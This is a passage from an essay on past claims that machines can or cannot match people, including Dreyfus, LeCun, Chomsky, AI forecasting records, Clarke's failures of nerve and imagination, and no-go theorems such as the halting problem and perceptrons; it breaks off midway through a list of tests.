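
In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and he described how a ten-year-old had beaten one of the best programs. He did not say that computers would never play chess, contrary to the story told about him. In 1967 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing bulletin ran a joking headline that the program could beat Dreyfus even though a ten-year-old could beat the program. Dreyfus complained in print that he had never said a computer would not play chess.

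Dreyfus thought that strong chess players first sense which part of the board matters, and only then work through possible moves. Programs of his day lacked this sense and had to count through the moves. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion, so playing well does not require the sense Dreyfus described.

In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explained this, because it is too obvious to write down. ChatGPT came out that November and could say what happens to the object. Few people have written down the rule, but many have written about its consequences, such as tea spilling when somebody bumps into a table.

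LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what its training text explicitly explains. His wider view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be correct. Carrying a full tray through a crowded room is still hard for robots, and much harder than answering a question about a table.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky thinks children are born with a grammar that restricts which languages they can learn. No human language, for example, has a rule that puts a word ending exactly four words after the verb. If a program learns a language with such a rule as easily as it learns English, its success with English reveals little about how people learn.

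In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They created impossible languages by altering English text, for example by shuffling the words, reversing parts of sentences, or moving a verb's ending four words along. They then trained a separate small model with the same design as GPT-2 on each version. The models learned ordinary English faster and predicted it better than the impossible languages, and the difference was largest for the most thoroughly shuffled ones.

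Later work has made the result less clear. Tim Hunter objected that the experiment didn't test the contrast Chomsky cares about, between rules that count words and rules that depend on how words group into phrases. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 12 languages and found that the models mostly, but not perfectly, separated real languages from impossible ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues found that a model learned both kinds about equally well in most of their comparisons. The claim that LLMs learn both with "equal facility" is therefore false for badly scrambled languages and unsettled for subtler cases. The dispute is about whether LLMs are good models of human learning, and neither outcome would limit how well they can use English.

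### Turing's explanation

By 1950, Turing had met many claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". His examples include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, using words properly, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other.

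Turing thought people were drawing conclusions about all possible machines from the ones they had seen. He considered this kind of inference reasonable but thought they were applying it to the wrong material. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the tiny memories of existing machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a memory of even a thousand digits was very rare.

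Turing's explanation, that people generalise from the machines they have seen, is more specific than the later ones from Arthur C. Clarke and Dennett, who both blamed failures of imagination. It fits several of the cases. Bar-Hillel generalised from dictionaries and hand-written rules, and Newcomb from the engines and materials he knew. But it doesn't answer everyone who expects a permanent gap. Lucas, for example, argued from a theorem about all formal systems, so his conclusion didn't depend on the computers he had seen. Turing's warning also applies to optimists who argue that machines will catch up because they have kept improving, since they too are generalising from the machines we have seen.

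### When a solved task stops counting

AI researchers complain that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which they call the AI effect. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Turing had already noticed that when he described how a machine might do something machines supposedly couldn't do, people thought the method, whatever it was, must be "rather base".

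Dembski grants that Deep Blue was a "genius" at chess, but he adds that computers had already been geniuses at arithmetic, and that real genius means moving freely among different kinds of problem. If every success moves a task into the same category as arithmetic, no series of successes can count against his view.

Critics reply that the task was only a test for some ability, and the machine passed without having it. In chess they have a strong case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing else. Hofstadter had overestimated how much chess reveals about intelligence, and it was reasonable for him and others to stop using it as a test.

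But the reply needs rechecking when the methods change. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as the chess program Stockfish, because it used a neural network to select which moves to consider. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that played fast online games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. These programs have something like the sense of the board that Dreyfus described, so their success can't be attributed to counting through moves.

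The reply is also weaker for translation. Bar-Hillel chose his sentence because nobody could translate it without knowing the sizes of things. A program might translate that one sentence correctly by luck or memory. If it succeeds on thousands of new sentences about boxes, pens, trophies and suitcases, it has something that serves the same function as that knowledge.

### Impossibility claims that held

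In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, and in the 250 years since, no one has achieved either.

Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. If the circle has a radius of 1, its area is π, so each side of the square must be √π. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can only produce lengths that you can get from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so neither π nor √π can be constructed this way. The proof applies only to ruler and compass, and Archimedes had already shown how to draw such a square using a spiral.

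Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. A typical design is a wheel with weights on hinged arms that swing outwards on one side, supposedly pulling that side down forever. After a full turn, each weight is back at its original height, so gravity has added no net energy, and friction has taken some away.

Inventors of perpetual motion machines also cite the history of flight. *Historical Perspective* appears on a website named after Johann Bessler's wheel, an alleged perpetual motion machine of the early eighteenth century. It quotes Newcomb's sentence about known forces and claims that the Wright brothers used principles completely unknown to physics. In fact, they started from an existing formula for lift and corrected it with their own measurements. If Newcomb's mistake were enough to show that AGI is possible, it would also be enough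 to show that Bessler's wheel is possible.

### What a list of failures leaves out

People mostly remember claims of impossibility that were refuted and rarely discuss the many that were correct, so a list of remembered claims can greatly exaggerate how often such claims fail. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that experts have made 1,000 such claims, and that people remember half of those that failed but only one in 90 of the others.

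| Invented example | Claims made | Claims remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 100 | 50 |
| Not refuted | 900 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |
| Share refuted | 10% | 83% |

In this example, experts are wrong about impossibility one time in ten, but someone who judged by the remembered claims would think they were nearly always wrong. The claims by Comte, Newcomb, Rutherford and Bar-Hillel are famous largely because they failed, so we can't infer the true error rate from them either.

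The record is also biased in the other direction, because a claim that something will never happen can be refuted at any time but can't be confirmed without a proof. Bar-Hillel's claim would have counted as "not refuted" for about half a century. If 200 of the 900 surviving claims in the example fail later, the true failure rate is 30%. Nobody has compiled a complete list of impossibility claims, so the probability that the next one is wrong can't be reliably estimated from the record.

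### Which kinds of claim failed

The record is more useful for comparing people's grounds for their claims. This table omits Dreyfus on chess and Dembski on translation because neither said the task was impossible.

| Ground | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass | Held |
| Theorem | A neural network with one layer of weights can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on | Held, but a network with two layers can |
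| Physical law | Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine | Held |
| Engineering limit | Newcomb on flight with known materials and forces | Failed |
| Engineering limit | Rutherford on power from atoms | Failed, though right about the process he discussed |
| No known method | Comte on the chemistry of stars | Failed |
| No known method | Bar-Hillel on translation | Failed |
| No known method | LeCun on the moving table | Failed |
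| Theory of how people and programs learn | Chomsky on impossible languages | Partly false, partly unsettled |

The claims based on a theorem or an established law held, while those based on engineering limits or the lack of a method failed when somebody found another way. The sample is small and biased, and the rule has exceptions. For example, the French Academy was right to give up on squaring the circle, although it had no proof, only a long history of failed attempts.

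A theorem can also be correct but not apply to the systems in question. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Papert, the organiser of Dreyfus's chess match, published the correct result about single-layer networks. They also suspected that networks with more layers would prove sterile, but every modern LLM has many layers.

The arguments for a permanent gap fall into different groups in the same table. Lucas and Penrose rely on Gödel's theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues base their Ingenia Theorem on results about intractable problems. Nobody disputes Gödel's theorem, and critics of the Ingenia Theorem mostly accept the earlier results it builds on. But whether these results apply to human minds and to the machines people might build is as doubtful as the step from single-layer to multilayer networks. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to perpetual motion, but their evidence is that every known way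 of modelling a complex system fails. They therefore belong in the same group as Bar-Hillel, whose mistake went unrecognised for more than half a century.

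## What became of earlier promises that machines would soon match people

The people who expected machines to match people also have a poor record, at least on dates. Some of what they promised arrived decades late, often by methods they hadn't foreseen.

### From Dartmouth to *Life* magazine

Artificial intelligence got its name from McCarthy's *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which he wrote with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. Even this limited prediction was too hopeful. The most impressive program at the workshop,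 which proved theorems in logic, came from a project that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already begun elsewhere. It took more than sixty years to produce chatbots that use language well.

Newell and Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made bolder predictions in a speech they wrote in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces four of them, each with a deadline of ten years.

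| Prediction | By 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Programs could beat some amateurs | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics find beautiful | Computers had composed, but won little praise | Some listeners have mistaken a program's pieces for Bach's |
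| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No | Still no |

In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Herbert Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but his chess prediction took forty years to come true, not the ten he had specified.

Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this sentence to 1965, but Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces it to a 1960 book. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985. By then, companies were buying expert systems, which often failed when a case fell outside their hand-written rules. Machines now do a good deal of office work and programming, but no robot can take over an ordinary plumber's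 job.

The most notorious forecast appeared in *Life* magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record in their histories of AI that Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him. This is believable, since the article is careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". But it also reports that many of Minsky's colleagues found his timetable wishful and asked for 15 years instead. Even if the quotation is wrong, Minsky was an optimist, since he had written in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

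No such machine appeared within eight years, or within fifteen. Critical government reports in Britain and the United States led to deep funding cuts in the 1970s, known as the first "AI winter". A chatbot can now explain Shakespeare and tell jokes, but no single machine can do everything on the list.

### Computers, scans and cars

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would converse, translate and reason by performing many logical inferences at once. It spent about 54 billion yen (more than $400 million at the time). By its end, the project had produced working parallel machines, but they could not hold a conversation and few companies wanted them. Mitchell attributes the failure to the systems' brittleness, because the experts who supplied the rules relied on common sense that nobody had written down. Computers now converse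 and translate, but not by the logical rules the project was designed around.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he said it might take ten. In 2021 hospitals still depended on radiologists, and in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He was closer to right about that narrower task. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI found at least as many breast cancers as those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do. But a program can read many scans well without replacing radiologists, who also examine patients, advise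 other doctors and take responsibility for difficult cases.

Mitchell collects similar promises about cars. In a 2015 headline, *The Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. Neither prediction had come true when Mitchell wrote in 2021. Waymo now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week in several American cities, using a few thousand cars. Driverless cars therefore work in places that Waymo has prepared for, but most people still have to drive themselves.

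### Counting the forecasts

Famous failures are a biased sample of promises about AI, just as they are of impossibility claims. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader sample. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving if they gave probabilities.

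The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without those beyond 2100. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

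Their most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

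| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. The AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

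Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the rest, and they suspected that newer forecasts contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* disputes this inference. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted that AI would arrive in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By 2011 six of the nine forecasts would have failed, and half of those six would be ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of all nine. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter time ranges than the full set even if forecasters never change their habits. A close resemblance between the failed forecasts and the full set is not evidence that new forecasts are as bad as the failed ones.

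The habit of placing AGI about twenty years away also has an innocent explanation. If you think AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, you should always see an even chance of it arriving within the next twenty years. You could repeat that forecast for decades without contradicting yourself, though it would mean that nothing you learned in that time had changed your estimate.

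People who publish predictions also tend to be more optimistic than those who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, puts the difference at roughly a decade. The difference was larger in the early 1970s, when *Life* reported forecasts of three to fifteen years, while the 63 people surveyed by the AI researcher Donald Michie gave a median answer of fifty. His form had no option between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough, but it suggests that the famous promises did not represent the whole field.

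### Who turned out to be right

The experts behind the Dartmouth proposal had better credentials than Dreyfus, their best-known critic, but their predictions were less accurate than his. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) think a fair-minded reader in 1955 would have trusted the proposal, because its organisers had built computers and programming languages and had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Dreyfus had no training in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he identified ambiguity and context as serious obstacles. He went too far, however, in suggesting that computers were already near their limit.

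Armstrong and colleagues also checked the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. They split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true, and 46% as false or weakly false. This is a respectable score for forecasts that were often quite specific. But in his own reviews, Kurzweil credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his judgement of how well he had done.

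### Why the dates came too early

Mitchell attributes overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. The first is treating narrow and general intelligence as points on one continuum, so that any success on a narrow task counts as progress towards AGI. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

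It's hard to predict which advances will contribute to more general systems. Deep Blue's method of examining millions of chess positions contributed little to them. The perceptron, a simple neural network, looked no more promising in 1958, when *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, write and be conscious of its existence. The report was absurd as a near-term forecast, but today's language models descend partly from the perceptron. Dreyfus was right that an early success doesn't show how much work remains, but it may still be a step in the right direction.

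The second fallacy is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers like an adult long before they could see and move like a one-year-old. He thought we don't notice how difficult perception and movement are because evolution has refined them over a billion years. This helps explain why the Dartmouth group underestimated how hard language would be, and why machines that solve research problems in mathematics still struggle with housework.

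Mitchell's third fallacy is taking a name as evidence of an ability. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it did. The names of benchmarks can mislead in the same way. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned only which words in a question tend to go with which answers.

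The fourth fallacy is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power and the right software would reproduce it without a body. Mitchell is less convincing here, because the success of LLMs, which have no bodies, counts against her view and Dreyfus's similar one. She also never claims that the gap is permanent, and all four fallacies are reasons to doubt predictions that machines will soon match people.

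### "Soon" and "ever"

Fusion power shows that a technology can be possible and still take much longer than predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, was once due to switch on in 2016, but its partners now expect research to begin in 2034. Yet the physics is sound. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from a working power station.

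Some predicted dates also slip because a condition attached to the forecast isn't met. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for fusion power at different funding levels, and projected that the lowest level would never produce a working reactor. Actual funding later fell below that level.

When AGI fails to arrive by a predicted date, the forecast was wrong, but that is only weak evidence that machines will never match people. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AGI is achievable, and that if it is, it's equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten decades. After two decades without it, you should lower your estimate that it's achievable from 50% to about 44%. If you had been certain that AGI would arrive within those two decades if it was achievable at all, its absence would imply that it isn't achievable. But you may instead have been too sure of the date, and the history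 of AI forecasts makes that the more likely mistake.

Missed deadlines don't show whether a technology will eventually work. Inventors have failed to deliver both fusion power and perpetual motion machines on time, but physics allows fusion power and rules out perpetual motion. The failed predictions of Minsky and Musk are therefore weak evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the gap is permanent, and their opponents gain little by blaming those failures on impatience.

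### Forecasts that came too late

Some recent forecasters have instead underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would achieve by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Their median forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent track records gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their AI systems had reached that standard.

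The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. But those forecasts were about tests with clear answers, which machines have mastered faster than most other work, so the errors don't show that the same experts are too cautious about AGI.

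## How to tell a false impossibility from a false possibility

Experts have wrongly called things impossible and wrongly called things possible, for different reasons. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways of making the first mistake. A blog reposted the two chapters that describe them as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017).

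Clarke calls it a "failure of nerve" when someone has the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot anything to the moon. He calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, and concluded that the explosive couldn't lift itself. His mistake was to assume that the fuel has to escape too. More than ten grams of it can burn near the ground and give their energy to one gram of cargo. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the moon would need a million tons at take-off for every pound carried. Clarke puts the real figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful path and such a low acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

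In a "failure of imagination", people don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of 1890 that two pieces of metal, harmless when apart, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when brought together. The scientist would have had excellent reasons to reject the claim, because every known source of energy was far too weak. Nobody had yet discovered that uranium nuclei can split.

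A critic can detect a failure of nerve at the time by checking the assumptions, as any rocket engineer could have done with Campbell's, but can recognize a failure of imagination only afterwards. The possibility that a vital fact is missing is a reason for modesty, but it isn't evidence that a particular machine will work.

Dennett warned in 1991 against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. In an essay on AI, he suggests that philosophers are held back as much by "their sense of silliness" as by logic. He thinks Hobbes and Leibniz would never have bothered to ask what a million tiny gears could do if they spun millions of times a second. The idea contains no contradiction, but they couldn't have taken it seriously. A modern chip has billions of switches that change state even faster.

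Clarke also made the opposite mistake. In a magazine article from around 1970, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001. He had helped invent HAL 9000, Dembski's example of an illusion of possibility, when he co-wrote the film *2001* with Kubrick.

### When imagining something is evidence

Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that people can seem to imagine something impossible. He thought that someone who claims to imagine water that isn't H₂O is imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. "Water" is our word for the stuff that actually fills the lakes, and that stuff is H₂O. The other liquid may be possible, but it is a mistake to call it water.

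In 1993 Stephen Yablo argued that imagining something is evidence that it is possible only if you imagine a situation in which it would be true. Failing to notice a contradiction isn't enough. For example, you can easily imagine a computer printing a huge even number and mathematicians celebrating it as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. But that could happen even if the conjecture were true and the mathematicians had made a mistake. Peter van Inwagen made a similar point about transparent iron. If you picture a scientist holding up a clear lump and accepting a Nobel prize, you still haven't pictured how iron could let light through.

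HAL is like the clear lump. To portray him, Kubrick needed only a red lens and an actor reading from a script, and the film doesn't show how a machine could choose those words. Dembski is therefore right that the film is no evidence that anyone can build HAL, but it is no evidence against it either. In a 1902 film by Georges Méliès, travellers reached the moon by being fired from a cannon, and in 1969 people got there by rocket. Dembski's example refutes the argument from fiction, but the serious case for AGI, such as Chalmers's, starts from brains and evolution.

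Kripke's kind of mistake matters more for the understanding gap. A machine that did everything HAL does would match his performance whatever was inside it. But someone who claims to imagine a machine that understands may only be imagining one that talks as if it did. Likewise, when Searle's supporters imagine a machine that talks perfectly and understands nothing, they may only be imagining one in which they can't see any understanding.

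### A proof that works

Some impossibility claims are beyond reasonable doubt. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had a program H that always answered this correctly. They could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
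2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

The proof is convincing because its only doubtful assumption is that H exists. Given H, anyone could write D in a few lines, so the contradiction must come from assuming that H exists.

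The halting problem proof rules out a program that can always tell whether other programs will finish, but not one that is often useful. In 2006 Microsoft researchers described Terminator, a tool that could prove that many real programs would finish. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory and a fixed input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, and a larger computer could in principle detect the repetition. This rarely helps in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

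Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 limits that matter for AI, including this one. They mark several as unproven and find that some theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that restrict their use. Nothing on the list is a theorem that machines can't match people. But Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, so their survey wasn't a neutral search for such a barrier.

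### One layer and two

Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are correct, but many readers applied them to the wrong networks. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, XOR requires four things:

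- With both inputs at 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input at 1, the output is 1, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second input at 1, the output is 1, so *b* > *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, the output is 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can satisfy all the conditions.

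A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is above 0.5, and another outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

| Inputs | Sum above 0.5? | Sum above 1.5? | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

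Minsky and Papert knew this. They also proved harder results, for example that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only part of a picture can't determine whether the number of black squares is odd. In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to find the weights of a network with several layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised one in 1986 and tested it on XOR, among other problems. Minsky and Papert's pessimism about deeper networks was a guess that didn't follow from their theorems.

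### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped to find "hidden variables", further facts about each particle that would determine the result exactly. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists believed ruled out hidden variables.

In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. Von Neumann made the disputed assumption that this would also hold for a group of particles that all had the same hidden variables.

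For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let A be the spin towards the north and B the spin towards the east. Quantum mechanics treats A + B as a quantity of its own, which physicists measure along the north-east direction and which is always about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables fix every result, then all the electrons in von Neumann's group give the same value for A, and likewise for B and for A + B. Each average is just that value, so if the averages add up, as von Neumann assumed, the values must too. But adding +1 or −1 to +1 or −1 gives 2, 0 or −2, never ±1.41, so his assumption rules out hidden variables.

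The philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann in 1935, and the physicist John Bell in 1966, objected that only the averages over ordinary groups of electrons have to add up. Suppose physicists prepare electrons so that A is always +1. B then averages 0. A + B is +1.41 about 85% of the time and −1.41 otherwise, so it averages 1, the sum of the two separate averages. A theory could reproduce all these averages without making the values add up for each electron.

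In 1952 David Bohm had already published a working example, a theory in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. It gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Even so, as Dardashti notes in *No-Go Theorems* (2021), two physicists wrote in 1963 that von Neumann had given an "early and rather decisive answer".

Historians still dispute what von Neumann meant. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, and that Hermann and Bell both missed this. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Hermann and Bell. They identify four assumptions in the proof and argue that von Neumann overlooked the possibility of dropping the one about averages. On either account, anyone who cited his proof against every hidden-variable theory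 was wrong. The story that physicists ignored Hermann for thirty years may be oversimplified, and Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, asks readers to look beyond hagiography.

Bell himself proved a better theorem in 1964, which shows that hidden variables can't reproduce all the quantum predictions if distant particles have no instantaneous influence on each other. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that theorems of this kind lose their force when the question is what we can build. An ordinary computer can reproduce the quantum statistics because its parts can exchange signals. Similarly, proving that no machine works like a brain wouldn't show that no machine can produce the same results.

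### Which assumption could go?

Physicists call a result like von Neumann's a no-go theorem. Dardashti explains that such a theorem starts from physical assumptions, a mathematical way of representing them, and a framework such as a particular theory. It then derives a contradiction with some goal, or with something else physicists believe. Physicists must give up at least one of these, but the theorem doesn't show which. People tend to give up the goal, because it is the only part that nobody has established yet.

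In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can't combine, except trivially, with the symmetries that relate different types of particle. This largely ended attempts to unify them. Within a few years, however, three groups had combined them in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups had set out to evade the theorem, and their original papers didn't mention it. They used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted without listing it among their assumptions. (Supersymmetry is mathematically consistent, but experiments have found no sign of it in nature.)

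Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first a guide to what researchers might change. If every alternative also fails, the case for impossibility is stronger.

His question is also useful for the arguments about machines. Lucas's argument fails if the machine is allowed to make mistakes, and the Ingenia Theorem no longer applies if Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour. Each relies on an assumption that a real AGI wouldn't have to satisfy.

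### Deutsch's criterion

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposed that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He argues that if people could never do something no matter what they knew, this would itself be a testable regularity in nature, and so a law. Deutsch thinks the known laws allow AGI, but in a 2012 essay he complained that the field had made no progress in six decades because nobody understood how minds create new explanations.

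Deutsch's criterion depends on the words "given the right knowledge", but some knowledge may be unobtainable, as Landgrebe and Smith say of the mind. For example, the basic laws of physics are reversible, so in principle the smoke, ash and light from a burnt manuscript still determine its text, but nobody could ever collect them. Deutsch could reply that some law must then forbid collecting them. In that case, we can't apply his criterion until we know everything the laws imply.

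We usually know much less than that. "No known law forbids it" is a weaker claim than "no law forbids it", and even known principles can have consequences that nobody has noticed. In 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann expected a general method for logic and knew of no barrier to it, though one existed.

Clarke went further than Deutsch, writing that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. His own example of Charles Babbage suggests that wanting a machine may not be enough to get it built within a lifetime. Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s and wanted it for most of his life, but never managed to build it. A dozen years after his death, a biographer wrote that it would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. Engineers proved the biographer wrong in the 1940s by building electronic computers.

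### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a claim that something can or can't be done.

1. Is there a proof, and do its assumptions fit the real case? The assumptions nobody has written down need the closest look.
2. Does the argument also rule out something that people or existing machines already do? If so, it contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.
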